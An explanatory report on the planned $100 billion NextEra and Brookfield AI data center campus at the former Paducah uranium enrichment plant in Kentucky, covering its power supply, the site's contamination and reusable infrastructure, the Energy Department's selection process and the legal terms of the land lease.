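# The NextEra and Brookfield plan for a $100 billion AI data center campus at the former Paducah uranium plant in Kentucky

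## What was announced, by whom, and what is still only planned

The Paducah American Energy Hub is a proposed artificial intelligence (AI) data center campus in McCracken County, in far western Kentucky, with a gas-fired power plant and a large set of batteries to serve it. The campus would stand on the grounds of the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which enriched uranium for nuclear weapons and later for reactors until it closed in 2013. The US Department of Energy, which still owns the site, announced the plan on July 29, 2026, jointly with the investment firm Brookfield, the power company NextEra Energy and three local electric utilities. They put the investment at $100 billion.

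The campus would draw up to 1.8 gigawatts (GW) of electricity. NextEra would build up to 2 GW of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of battery storage. A traditional nuclear power plant produces roughly 1 GW, according to *$100B data center, gas-fired power plant to be developed around Paducah* (2026), a report from the event by the local public radio station, WKMS. The partners hope to open the first parts as early as 2028 and to finish in 2031, according to the department, or in 2032, according to the companies.

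Energy Secretary Chris Wright, the Republican congressman Andy Barr and several company executives presented the plan in a tent on the plant's grounds, to a crowd that included many of the site's workers. Brookfield's chief executive, Bruce Flatt, called the $100 billion "the first phase" of the firm's plans in western Kentucky. Barr had lobbied Wright for the project. In a statement in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), he said he had first spoken with local and state officials, who strongly supported it. Those officials apparently did not include the governor, Andy Beshear, a Democrat. Two days later, *Republicans are applauding a massive Kentucky data center project* (James, 2026) reported that Beshear said he was out of the loop.

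Paducah is one of several old nuclear sites the department is trying to reuse in this way. The department announced a similar project at its Portsmouth plant in Ohio in March 2026, and earlier in July it picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for another at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina (Associated Press, *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center*, ABC News, 2026).

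### Who would do what

The Department of Energy owns the site and would lease out part of it. It invited offers in November 2025 and chose Brookfield and NextEra in July 2026. The city and county had no vote in that choice. "The Department of Energy is leasing the land and choosing the partners," Paducah Mayor George Bray told Niemeyer (2026) in *Hyperscale data center, natural gas-fired project planned for Paducah’s former nuclear plant*. Bray thought local regulation and oversight could still protect residents.

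Brookfield would build, finance and operate the campus. The New York-based firm manages more than $1 trillion for institutions and individuals, invested in infrastructure, energy, real estate, private equity and credit. Data centers are already a large part of its business. It does not develop leading AI models, so the campus would need outside customers.

NextEra would build and own the power plant and batteries and upgrade the existing transmission equipment. The company, based in Juno Beach, Florida, owns Florida Power & Light, the largest electric utility in the United States. The branch working in Paducah is NextEra Energy Resources, which calls itself the country's largest builder of energy infrastructure.

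The campus would nonetheless buy its electricity through the local utilities. Big Rivers Electric Corporation, a not-for-profit cooperative, would supply it wholesale. Big Rivers generates power or buys it in bulk, then transmits it to the three smaller cooperatives that own Big Rivers, which sell it to homes, farms and businesses. One of the three, Jackson Purchase Energy Cooperative, would be the campus's retail supplier. It is based in Paducah and has about 23,000 members in six counties.

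The campus would be an enormous customer for both cooperatives. NextEra Energy's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus* (2026), the companies' joint release, lists Big Rivers' total capacity as 1,114 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt), including power under contract from a federal agency. The campus could draw 1,800 MW, or 1.6 times that. Big Rivers could not supply this with its current capacity, so the plan includes a power plant. Neither the department nor the companies explained in their July releases on what terms NextEra's output would reach Big Rivers.

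Paducah Power System, the third utility, belongs to the city and serves about 22,500 customers. Its title in the plan is "community supporter", and the partners gave it no part in supplying the campus. (A Reuters story, which ran as BNN Bloomberg's *NextEra, Brookfield plan US$100 billion data centre at U.S. uranium site*, grouped it with the two cooperatives as a provider of wholesale and distribution services. The companies' own release does not support that.)

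The location of the power plant was still undecided. The partners' fact sheet (Paducah American Energy Hub, 2026) lists 600 acres for the campus, 200 for the gas plant and 300 for the batteries, a total of 1,100 acres. The lease would cover about 785 acres, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026). That is enough for the campus, but the remaining 185 acres or so would be slightly too small for the gas plant. In July the department spoke of building the energy facilities "at or near" the campus, and the partners said they would choose the locations after more study and discussion with the community.

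### What the gigawatts mean

A gigawatt (GW) measures how fast electricity flows at a given moment, like the speed of a car. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) measures the energy delivered over time, like the distance driven. A campus that draws 1.8 GW uses 1.8 GWh in an hour, 43.2 GWh in a day, and about 15,800 GWh in a year. Actual yearly use would be lower because data centers do not run at full power all the time. Utilities usually estimate that one gigawatt supplies about 750,000 homes, so 1.8 GW would supply about 1.35 million.

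The batteries' 2.6 GW is the maximum rate at which they could deliver electricity, and the partners did not announce how long they could sustain it. If the batteries held enough for one hour at full output, they would store 2.6 GWh and could supply the whole campus for a little under an hour and a half. If they held enough for four hours, they could supply it for nearly six. The partners added the 2.6 GW to the gas plant's 2 GW to arrive at "up to 4.6 GW of dedicated generation resources". Only the gas plant's 2 GW is generating capacity, because batteries store electricity from another source and return it later, with some loss.

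*Paducah American Energy Hub*, NextEra Energy Resources' page on the project, lists 1.8 GW as "utility load", the most power the campus could draw from the grid. The Reuters story mistakenly described this as electricity the project could supply to the grid. The companies also announced "over 1.2 GW of compute capacity", the power available to the computing equipment. That would leave up to 0.6 GW, a third of the total, for cooling, losses in transformers and other electrical equipment, and reserve.

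That ratio, called the peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE), is fairly high. It is the power capacity of the whole facility divided by that of its computing hardware. In its *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for real sites run by the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else's. The cooling may account for some of the difference. Wright said the Paducah system would circulate fluid in a closed loop and give off its heat to the air, and air cooling tends to use more power than evaporating water does. Cautious wording may account for the rest, because "up to" 1.8 and "over" 1.2 both allow a ratio below 1.5. The companies have not published a breakdown.

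### What a campus of this size does

A large AI data center holds many thousands of specialized, networked chips, along with their cooling, substations and backup power. Companies use these centers to experiment on AI models, train them, and run finished models for users, according to Epoch AI. A single campus can do all of this at once or split its space among several customers. The Paducah partners expect theirs to host computation for "America's most advanced artificial intelligence companies", according to the Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but have not said how much of that computation would be training.

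The 1.2 GW figure is the better one for comparing Paducah with sites that already operate, because Epoch AI ranks data centers by the power available to their computing hardware. The largest it knew of in late 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 MW. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, was second at 1,037 MW. Epoch AI expects about one in five of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Based on these estimates, Paducah at full size would be about as big as the biggest AI data center running today.

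The Paducah campus would not be the largest AI data center by the time it was finished. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) projects that five campuses already under construction will each pass 1,500 MW of computing power by the end of 2028. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, is projected to reach 2,263 MW. Even if Paducah ran as efficiently as Epoch AI assumes Google's data centers do, its 1.8 GW would support only 1,500 MW of computing. That would put it just below fifth place on the list, about three or four years after those five.

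### What was settled in July 2026

Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, reported that the department and the companies said they had signed a partnership. The companies' release does not mention a signature. It describes a "strategic partnership" and makes the whole project "subject to negotiation and execution of definitive documentation", meaning that the parties had yet to agree on and sign the final contracts. The two accounts are compatible if the partners had signed a preliminary agreement.

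The announcement's wording is a poor guide to what is settled and what is only planned. The joint release says Big Rivers "will provide" wholesale service, while the partners' fact sheet says it "would provide" it. In the usual securities-law notice at the end of the release, NextEra lists both "will" and "would" among the words that mark an expectation about the future, and warns investors not to rely too heavily on such statements. On its project page, NextEra labels every figure, including the $100 billion, as an estimate over the project's first 20 years and subject to change.

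| Commitment | Where it stood at the announcement |
|---|---|
| Land lease | The department had selected Brookfield to lease the land. The partners announced no signed lease. |
| Power contract | Big Rivers and Jackson Purchase had a proposed agreement to serve the campus. It needed approval from the Kentucky Public Service Commission. |
| Permits | Technical and environmental studies were under way. The partners announced no permits, and approval to draw water still lay ahead. |
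| Customer | The partners expected leading AI companies to use the campus and named none. |
| Financing | Brookfield was to finance the campus, in a project the partners called privately funded. They named no lenders and gave no committed sum. |

The power contract is probably the easiest of these to follow from outside, because the Public Service Commission (PSC), which regulates both cooperatives for the state, publishes its case files. Arnold (2026), writing for Kentucky's electric cooperatives two days after the event, still called the agreement "proposed". In August, Big Rivers' *Regulatory Affairs & Compliance* page listed no Paducah contract among its open filings. This is weak evidence that none had been filed, because the page also lacked another data center contract that was before the PSC that summer.

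That other contract gives some idea of how long approval takes. It covers service to a subsidiary of the data center company TeraWulf, with Big Rivers as wholesale supplier and Kenergy, another of its member cooperatives, as retailer. The Kentucky Public Service Commission's docket for *Electronic Tariff Filing of Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2026) shows that Big Rivers filed the contract on April 14, 2026, and that the commission approved it on August 21, a little over four months later. A similar pace for Paducah would not seriously hinder a 2028 opening, but the commission might well want longer to review a customer that could draw more power than Big Rivers' entire present capacity.

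The lack of a customer seems the more serious problem. Brookfield can build before it signs tenants, but the more than 1.2 GW of computing will be useful only if AI companies commit to using it, and lenders will presumably want to know which companies those are.

Plans at this stage often shrink or fail. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, has tracked more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW announced since early 2021. Its *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of them and that only about a quarter of all the planned power will end up in use. The forecast covers a mixed group, and Paducah has advantages that many of the others lack, including a willing federal landlord and two very large companies behind it. But in July it was also near the start of the process, and the contracts that would bind those companies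 were still unsigned.

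## The former uranium plant: its history, contamination and reusable infrastructure

The case for building at Paducah rests mostly on what the uranium plant left behind. The developers call the site "industrial-ready", and the Department of Energy points to its transmission capacity, water system, fiber connections and open land. The plant used as much electricity as a large city for about 60 years, but the department has spent much of the time since the plant closed dismantling it.

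### How the plant worked

The Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, chose the site in 1950 for the second of three planned uranium enrichment plants. The plant shipped its first product in 1952, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Paducah Site Tour* (2012), a guide for visiting companies. It switched from producing uranium for weapons to producing it for reactor fuel in the mid-1960s. USEC leased and ran the plant from the 1990s, and by 2012 its electricity cost about $500 million a year. When the plant stopped operating in 2013, it was the last government-owned enrichment plant running in the United States, according to Nuclear News' *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah* (2025).

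Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form, or isotope, that splits to release energy in a reactor. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Most reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight.

Paducah enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. The process starts with uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine that turns to gas when gently heated. A compressor forces the gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter and move slightly faster, so they pass through the holes slightly more often. The gas that gets through is a little richer in uranium-235 and goes on to the next stage, while the rest returns to an earlier one.

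Each stage raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%. The lighter molecule has a mass of 349 units and the heavier one 352. Average speed is inversely proportional to the square root of mass, so the lighter molecules are faster by a factor of √(352/349), or about 1.0043. Enriching uranium from 0.7% to 2.75%, the usual upper limit at Paducah, means raising the ratio about fourfold, which would take more than 320 perfect stages in a row. Real stages separate less, and a plant that keeps drawing off product needs many more. Paducah had 1,760 stages in its four main buildings, arranged in two parallel chains.

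Every stage needed a compressor with its own electric motor, the largest rated at 3,300 horsepower, or about 2.5 MW. More than 90% of the electricity became waste heat. To remove it, the plant circulated about 500 million gallons of water a day through cooling towers, where 12 to 25 million gallons evaporated. A data center also turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, so both kinds of plant need a site with a very large power connection and some way of cooling.

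The plant was designed for a peak load of 3,040 MW but typically used between 700 and 2,000 MW, depending on how much uranium it had to produce and the price of electricity. The Department of Energy's *Paducah GDP Shutdown and Deactivation* gives 3,000 MW as actual use at peak enrichment. The campus's 1.8 GW would be about 59% of the design peak and near the top of the typical range. This corner of Kentucky has therefore carried such a load before and may still be able to.

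The uranium plant's electricity came over lines from the nearby Shawnee coal plant, which belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, and from Electric Energy, Inc. at Joppa, Illinois. Utilities across the Midwest also sold power to the uranium plant. Shawnee still runs, but TVA's *Shawnee Fossil Plant* lists its maximum output as just over 1,100 MW. Even if TVA supplied all of that to the campus, it would cover only about 60% of the campus's load.

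### What the plant left in the ground

The Environmental Protection Agency made Paducah a Superfund site in 1994, which put it on the federal priority list for cleanup. Niemeyer reported that the agency did so because hazardous and radioactive waste had contaminated the soil and water for decades.

The main pollutant in the groundwater is trichloroethene, a solvent that workers used to clean equipment until the early 1990s, according to ExchangeMonitor's *At Paducah*. It has spread beyond the site's boundary in plumes of polluted groundwater. The other well-known pollutant is technetium-99, a long-lived radioactive by-product of nuclear reactors. It arrived with traces of plutonium and neptunium in recycled uranium, which the plant took as feed until 1985.

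Since August 1995, the Department of Energy has pumped up water from the northwest plume and used air to strip out the solvent. It has also worked to clean up the sources of the contamination. A department presentation from about 2015 described injecting steam beneath the building where workers had cleaned equipment, and preparing to drill into and treat the soil that feeds a plume to the southwest. This kind of contamination clears slowly, and the pumps are still needed three decades after they started.

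Before crews can demolish the four process buildings, they have to remove and cut up the converters, the large vessels that held the barriers. In February 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) reported that workers had cut up the last of 497 converters in C-333, one of the two largest buildings, and were turning to the other, C-337. The department also reported that it had torn down more than 180 structures across the site, with a combined footprint of 560,000 square feet, or about 13 acres. The four process buildings, which are still standing, cover 74 acres.

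Enrichment produces more depleted uranium, or "tails", than enriched uranium. The tails have lost most of their uranium-235. The plant drained them into 14-ton steel cylinders and stored these in outdoor yards. In 2012 the site held about 41,000 cylinders of feed, product and tails, and the Department of Energy owned about 30,000 of them. A separate plant on the site converts depleted uranium hexafluoride into a more stable form for storage or disposal.

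The department expects to finish the cleanup in 2065 at a cost of about $17 billion, according to *Federal government to turn western Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center*, an Associated Press story published by West Kentucky Star. The cleanup includes demolition, taking apart the converters, removing refrigerant and treating the groundwater. If Brookfield finished the campus in 2031, the nuclear cleanup next door would continue for another 34 years. The lease and federal cleanup law would determine who is liable for old contamination on the leased land.

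### What a data center could reuse

Transmission is the weakest part of the claim that the site is ready. Not all of the plant's own electrical equipment is still available, contrary to what Mayor George Bray told Niemeyer (2026) in *Data centers need massive power*, that "all the infrastructure around that power is still available."

The plant received electricity at 161,000 volts through four switchyards, fenced areas of transformers and circuit breakers that fed the process buildings. The Department of Energy took the last switchyard offline in early 2021, according to its *Downsizing 'Atomic City'* (2021). By then the cleanup needed only about 12 MW. A small TVA substation now supplies it, which the Department of Energy (2019) planned for up to 40 MW and ten years of service. The campus would need 45 times that capacity.

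Crews started dismantling the switchyards soon afterwards, beginning with C-537, which had once supplied up to 1,200 MW. The Department of Energy's *Dismantling Paducah Switchyards Supports Local Recycling, EM Cleanup* (2022) described workers removing metal for recycling, after an earlier transfer of about 500,000 gallons of transformer oil, and leaving the transformers and structural steel for later. In June 2026, seven weeks before the announcement, the Department of Energy (2026) cleared the removal of the remaining aboveground electrical equipment, which it described as no longer needed: transformers, breakers, and the transmission towers and inactive lines in or near the switchyards.

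The transmission lines outside the fence are a better prospect for reuse. Eighteen lines ran into the plant in 2012, and their routes and the regional network behind them may be what the U.S. Department of Energy means by "existing transmission capacity". But TVA owned twelve of the lines and Electric Energy owned the other six, so none belonged to Big Rivers, which is supposed to supply the campus. Big Rivers and NextEra would have to reach agreements with those owners, build new connections to Big Rivers' own grid, or both. Byron Gary, a lawyer with the nonprofit Kentucky Resources Council, expects the transmission upgrades in NextEra's share of the work to be significant.

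TeraWulf's data center site in Hancock County, Kentucky, was an aluminum smelter until 2022. The equipment that had delivered 482 MW stayed in place when the smelter closed, so TeraWulf bought a site with a working power connection. At Paducah, by contrast, the developers would have to install gigawatt-scale substations from scratch, and Niemeyer reported that transformers and other high-voltage equipment are in short supply nationally.

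The claim that the plant's infrastructure can be reused is much stronger for water. The plant's Ohio River intake and treatment works still operate. The works were built for about 30 million gallons a day and handled an average of 26 million in 2012. The developers expect the campus and the gas plant together to use less than 5 million gallons a day.

The site's water system has shrunk since the plant closed. The Department of Energy's *Water Pump Project Improves Efficiency, Sustainability at Paducah Site* (2023) put current needs at about 1 million gallons a day and described two new river pumps chosen to match that demand. A campus would probably need larger pumps again, and someone would have to inspect basins and pipes that date from the 1950s. That still looks far easier than building a new river intake. The main uncertainty is where the gas plant's water would come from, which NextEra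 was still studying.

**Fiber.** The department's announcement lists "fiber connectivity" among the site's advantages but doesn't give the route, carrier or capacity needed to judge it. AI companies using the campus would want several high-capacity lines on separate routes, so that one cut cable could not isolate it. A cleanup site has no obvious need for those, so the developers will presumably have to add some, a small job compared with the substations.

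**Roads and rail.** In 2012 the plant had 19 miles of road and nine miles of railroad track. Cleanup workers still need the roads every day, so the site itself is accessible, but access to the new parcels is less certain. General Matter, which has leased land nearby, had to start by clearing and grading its plot and making access routes, according to the Department of Energy's *CX-271063* (2026). Brookfield will probably have to do the same on a plot almost eight times as large. Transformers could be delivered by rail if the track is in good enough condition.

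The Department of Energy owns about 3,550 acres at Paducah, and in 2012 the plant's main security fence enclosed only 644 of them. The 785-acre parcel meant for the campus is larger than the fenced area, and process buildings take up much of that area. So the campus would probably stand mostly on the surrounding land, much of which Kentucky has managed as a wildlife area. Building there would help the schedule, because Brookfield would not have to wait for demolition, but it also means the campus would reuse the plant's location more than the plant itself.

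Land outside the fence may be contaminated, because the groundwater plumes extend beyond it. For ordinary building work, that mostly limits deep digging and the use of wells. The Department of Energy seems confident that tenants can manage this. In August 2026, it found in *DOE/EA-2327* (2026) that preparing General Matter's parcel would have no significant environmental impact. But that finding covers a different plot of about 100 acres and offers little evidence about the soil under the campus.

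### Two plans to enrich uranium again

Two other companies want to bring uranium enrichment back to the Paducah area, using methods that need far less electricity than gaseous diffusion.

General Matter, a startup that hopes to make fuel for advanced reactors, signed its lease with the department in 2025. It applied for a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal nuclear safety regulator, in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *General Matter submits licence application for enrichment plant* (2026). The NRC accepted the application on October 29, according to West Kentucky Star's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts General Matter application*. Acceptance only starts the review, and the company is preparing the site in the meantime.

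Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) is further along. It plans to build a $1.76 billion plant on 322 acres it owns next to the old plant. Its lasers would be tuned to excite only one isotope of uranium, changing that isotope's properties enough to separate it from the other. Much of the raw material would come from the cylinders in the department's yards, under a 2016 agreement for 200,000 metric tons of depleted uranium, or tails. Diffusion left some uranium-235 in the tails because extracting the rest would have taken too much electricity. GLE would raise the tails' uranium-235 concentration to that of natural uranium, and could enrich them further into reactor fuel.

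The NRC licensed GLE's laser enrichment plant on November 30, 2026, after a 16-month review. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reported that GLE had begun preparing the site but had not yet made a final decision to invest. Mercer (2026), in *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years*, gives 2030 as the target for commercial production. At full output, the plant could supply enrichment equal to 47% of what American reactor operators bought in 2025.

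The Kentucky Resources Council tried to stop the license. In May 2026 it asked the NRC for a hearing, arguing that the department had no legal authority to make the 2016 deal. This was not a new doubt. TMIA's *Update on Paducah Enrichment*, from an anti-nuclear group, notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has twice concluded that the department probably cannot sell the tails. (Some news reports on the dispute call the material "spent nuclear fuel". It is the leftover from enrichment, and did not come out of a reactor in this form.)

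A panel of three judges turned down the council's petition in July, according to WKMS's *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process* (2026). The council had based its standing, or right to bring a case, on a member who lived 17 miles from the site, which the panel ruled was too far away. The panel also rejected the council's arguments, including calls for a stricter earthquake study and for an analysis of GLE's and General Matter's combined effects. On the uranium deal, it held that the department's power to sell the tails was irrelevant to whether GLE could run a plant safely.

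The council appealed in August. Its director, Ashley Wilmes, argued that the uranium must be relevant, since it was a main reason for choosing Paducah. She has a point about the siting, but under the panel's reasoning, the license doesn't settle the legality of the sale, so opponents could raise that question again in a different court. If they won, GLE would keep its license but need another source of uranium.

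## How the Energy Department chose the developers and would lease them the land

The July 2026 announcement came almost 16 months after the Department of Energy listed possible sites. The department chose Brookfield and NextEra through a competition but has published little about how it went. By early December 2026, neither the department nor Brookfield had announced a signed lease.

### From 16 sites to two companies

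The search began in April 2025 with a request for information, which agencies use to gather companies' views before inviting bids. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) covered 16 sites, most of them national laboratories. The department wanted construction to start by the end of 2025 and data centers to be running by the end of 2027. Paducah's developers hope to open the first part of the campus in 2028, later than the department wanted.

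Any development at Paducah would need "input" from a local community reuse organization and a local citizens advisory board, though input is much weaker than a vote. The board supported the idea in *Artificial Intelligence on DOE Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Site* (2025), which includes a letter of support that a local economic development group sent to Energy Secretary Chris Wright that May.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for data centers. The Energy Department cites the order as one of its reasons for offering land. On July 24 the department narrowed its list of sites to four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina, and Paducah (U.S. Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025).

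The Paducah competition opened with a Request for Offer (RFO), dated October 31 and announced on November 4. Because the department was leasing out land, not buying anything, the usual federal purchasing rules did not apply. Sweetspot's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer*, a set of automated summaries of the bidding files, gives the timetable. Companies had until November 14 to send questions, could tour the site about five weeks later, on December 18, and had to submit offers by January 30, 2026. The technical part of an offer could be up to 50 pages long.

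NextEra, the local utilities and Brookfield teamed up to bid, according to the Paducah American Energy Hub. The department selected them in July 2026.

No rival bidder is publicly known. The department's announcements did not give the number of offers, the names of any losing bidders or any scores. In 2025 it had promised not to reveal which companies were interested in which site. An information day that the department held for its Oak Ridge site in October 2025 provides a little evidence of wider interest. Sweetspot's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure and Energy Generation on DOE Land* lists Oracle, Intel, AMD and NextEra among the attendees. Oak Ridge is a different site, and companies that attended did not necessarily bid, but NextEra was evidently looking at federal land before the Paducah competition opened. Without scores or a list of offers, outsiders also cannot tell whether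 Congressman Andy Barr's lobbying for Paducah affected the choice.

### What bidders had to accept

In *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), the U.S. Department of Energy told applicants that the developers it chose would build, operate and eventually decommission the projects, and that they alone would fund them. The department would sell them some services on the site but give them no money.

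The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, drew bidders' attention to the lease's "as is, where is" terms, under which a tenant takes the land in its present condition and the landlord does not promise to prepare it for building.

Applicants also had to secure their own grid connections, which may be the most expensive of these conditions. The department's 2025 request for information described Paducah as "designed for up to 3GW", but its bidding material gave a lower figure. Barber (2025), in *Paducah data center solicitation issued by DOE*, reported that the department expected three power lines beside the parcel to support over 500 megawatts. The campus could draw more than three times that.

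The department also told bidders that the site lay outside any utility's certified territory, according to Sweetspot. Kentucky normally gives each electric utility the exclusive right to serve its own area. If the department is right, Jackson Purchase Energy Cooperative had no automatic right to supply the campus, and the bidders chose it as a partner but could perhaps have proposed a different supplier.

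Bidders had to be American companies with majority American ownership, and the department checked them separately for foreign influence. A tenant would need the department's written consent before transferring any rights to a company under foreign influence. This requirement could matter if Brookfield, which invests for clients around the world, wants to sell part of the campus to some of them.

The department gave equal weight to four criteria: the project's chances of success, the bidder's experience, its budget and financing, and its plans for regulation and siting. Rent was not a criterion, although at Oak Ridge the "return to the government" was one of the two most important. The department seems to have cared more about getting something built at Paducah than about earning money from the land.

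### A preference for nuclear power and a gas plant

The department had encouraged bidders to propose nuclear or geothermal power, and said it would look favorably on projects that combined a data center with new nuclear generation. In December 2025, *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors* (Akers, 2025), by a department official, described a three-phase development at Paducah that would include "advanced nuclear power generation". The department then chose a project with 2 GW of gas-fired power and no reactor. The partners mention only "the potential for additional advanced energy technologies in the future".

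The department's rules allowed this. The department preferred nuclear power but opened the parcel to other kinds of generation, and none of its four criteria concerned the energy source. The batteries also fit its interest in new storage technology.

Speed is a weaker reason to prefer gas over nuclear than it first appears. The department wanted an "aggressive, yet achievable" schedule, with one to two years for building the data center, and Perkins Coie warned that new nuclear plants would take far longer. But bidders could propose a separate schedule for the power supply, based on normal practice for the technology, and the partners' fact sheet gives 2032 as the earliest date for the gas plant, four years after the campus might open. The department may have turned down a nuclear offer or never received a credible one.

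### The other sites

The department calls Paducah part of its American Energy Hubs initiative, through which its cleanup office wants to convert old nuclear sites to energy production, manufacturing and AI. The initiative does not appear to have its own funding or legal powers. Private companies would pay for the Paducah project, and the department would lease the land under much older laws. The initiative's name seems to be newer than the competition, which the department ran as the "Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program".

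In its July announcement, the U.S. Department of Energy said the Paducah partnership built on the model of Portsmouth, the department's other closed gaseous diffusion plant, in southern Ohio. The same project office manages both sites, and each covers about 3,500 acres. The Portsmouth plant was designed for 2.2 GW, compared with about 3 GW at Paducah.

Portsmouth, however, was not one of the four sites chosen in July 2025, and Perkins Coie did not include it among the competitions that followed. The U.S. Department of Energy announced the Portsmouth project with the Department of Commerce in *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026), calling it a "unique public-private partnership". The Energy Department apparently did not choose its Portsmouth partners through an open request like the one it used at Paducah.

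Savannah River is the closer comparison, because the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, ran a competition there and chose the contractor Amentum nine days before the Paducah announcement. Amentum plans a 1 GW data center with 2 GW of generation, first from gas and later from advanced nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*. That is a firmer commitment to nuclear power than the Paducah partners have made.

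The two announcements also differed in tone. NNSA (2026) said it had selected Amentum "to enter negotiations for a phased lease". MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reported that the agency stressed this was not a final award. At Paducah, Wright presented the project at a public event as a $100 billion investment. Legally, Brookfield seems to have been in much the same position as Amentum, selected but still needing to negotiate a lease.

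### Fitting 1,100 acres into 785

The land on offer, which the department calls Leasing Parcel B, is about 785 acres on the western side of the site. Kentucky's fish and wildlife agency has a license to use much of it for recreation. The department's bidding material connects the area with the Kentucky Ordnance Works, a Second World War explosives factory.

The partners' 1,100-acre plan is consistent with a 785-acre lease if some of the power equipment goes on other land. A Brookfield spokesperson told WKMS that the campus would use about 600 leased acres. That leaves 185 acres of the parcel for the gas and battery facilities, which need 500, so NextEra would have to find at least 315 acres elsewhere. This fits the partners' description, which puts the campus on the federal site and the energy facilities "nearby".

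In August the U.S. Department of Energy wrote that "the development" would sit on about 785 leased acres. The whole project would fit on that much land only if its layout shrank a lot. It could shrink somewhat, because the partners' acreage figures cover whole sites and the equipment would occupy only part of each.

The department could also offer Parcel C, a 188-acre site it announced plans to lease in April 2026 (U.S. Department of Energy, *Lease of Real Property (Leasing Parcel C)*, 2026). It has not linked that parcel to Brookfield or NextEra, however, and the two parcels together come to 973 acres, still 127 short. At least some of the power equipment will therefore probably stand on private land.

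### The law behind the lease

The department intends to lease the land under the Hall Amendment, part of a 1993 defense law. The amendment allows the department to lease out land it doesn't need at sites it is closing or converting. The initial term can't be longer than 10 years, but the lease can include an option to renew for longer if the energy secretary finds that this serves the public interest or national security. The rent can be below the market rate, and a tenant can pay some or all of it in services such as maintaining the property.

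The amendment also gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a role at Superfund sites such as Paducah. Before signing, the department must ask the EPA to agree that leasing the land on these terms is safe for people and the environment. If the EPA doesn't answer within 60 days, the department can go ahead.

A federal regulation, 10 CFR Part 770, covers the transfer of land at defense nuclear sites for economic development. It sets out what a proposal must contain and when the department can protect a new occupant against claims over old contamination. The department also cites section 120(h) of the Superfund law, which governs how federal agencies hand over contaminated property.

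### What the environmental finding covers

Federal agencies normally have to study the environmental effects of a major decision before making it. For routine types of action, they can skip the study by using a categorical exclusion. The department used one for Parcel B on May 4, 2026, 12 weeks before it announced the developers.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026) describes the action as "the transfer of real property by lease", gives the acreage and legal basis, and applies the exclusion for property transfers. The description does not mention a data center, a power plant, water or construction. The finding therefore allows the department to sign a lease without examining the environmental effects of building and running the campus.

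The official also certified that the department had not "segmented" the proposal, meaning split a large project into pieces small enough to avoid a full study. Opponents could reasonably challenge this. The exclusion for property transfers has long applied only if the foreseeable uses of the land won't significantly change its environmental impact. By May the department had been inviting data centers onto this parcel for six months, and a gigawatt-scale campus is a very different use from a wildlife area. The department could reply that it had not announced a developer or a design, that a lease by itself doesn't disturb the land, and that it can review construction later.

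The Energy Department did carry out later reviews for General Matter, the uranium company that leases the 100-acre Parcel A. It excluded the lease from environmental study in July 2025, then made separate decisions on clearing about 70 acres of trees that October and on grading the land the following April. It did not finish a fuller environmental assessment until August 2026. If the department treats Brookfield the same way, workers might clear the land before it completes a broader study of the campus.

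Protect McCracken County, a group of local residents, wants one independent study of the data center and both uranium projects. "Nobody's doing it," its co-founder Erica Moore told Niemeyer. Paducah's mayor, George Bray, thought this unlikely because the federal government controls the site and nobody had decided who would pay for the study or choose the firm to do it. Byron Gary of the Kentucky Resources Council worries that the department might find ways around the normal permitting process.

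The gas plant's location could also affect how much federal review it gets. If NextEra builds on leased federal land, the department has to approve that use. On private land there would be no federal lease to review, but the plant would still need its other permits.

### Who would be liable for contamination

The department would remain responsible for cleaning up what the uranium plant left behind. When the government sells contaminated land, Section 120(h) also requires it to promise in the deed that it has done the necessary cleanup and will do any more that proves necessary. Brookfield would lease the land, not buy it, so it would probably want similar promises in the lease.

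Brookfield could also ask for protection under Part 770, which means the department can agree to cover claims for injury or property damage caused by its own old contamination, except to the extent that the tenant contributed to the problem. Neither side has announced whether Brookfield asked for this.

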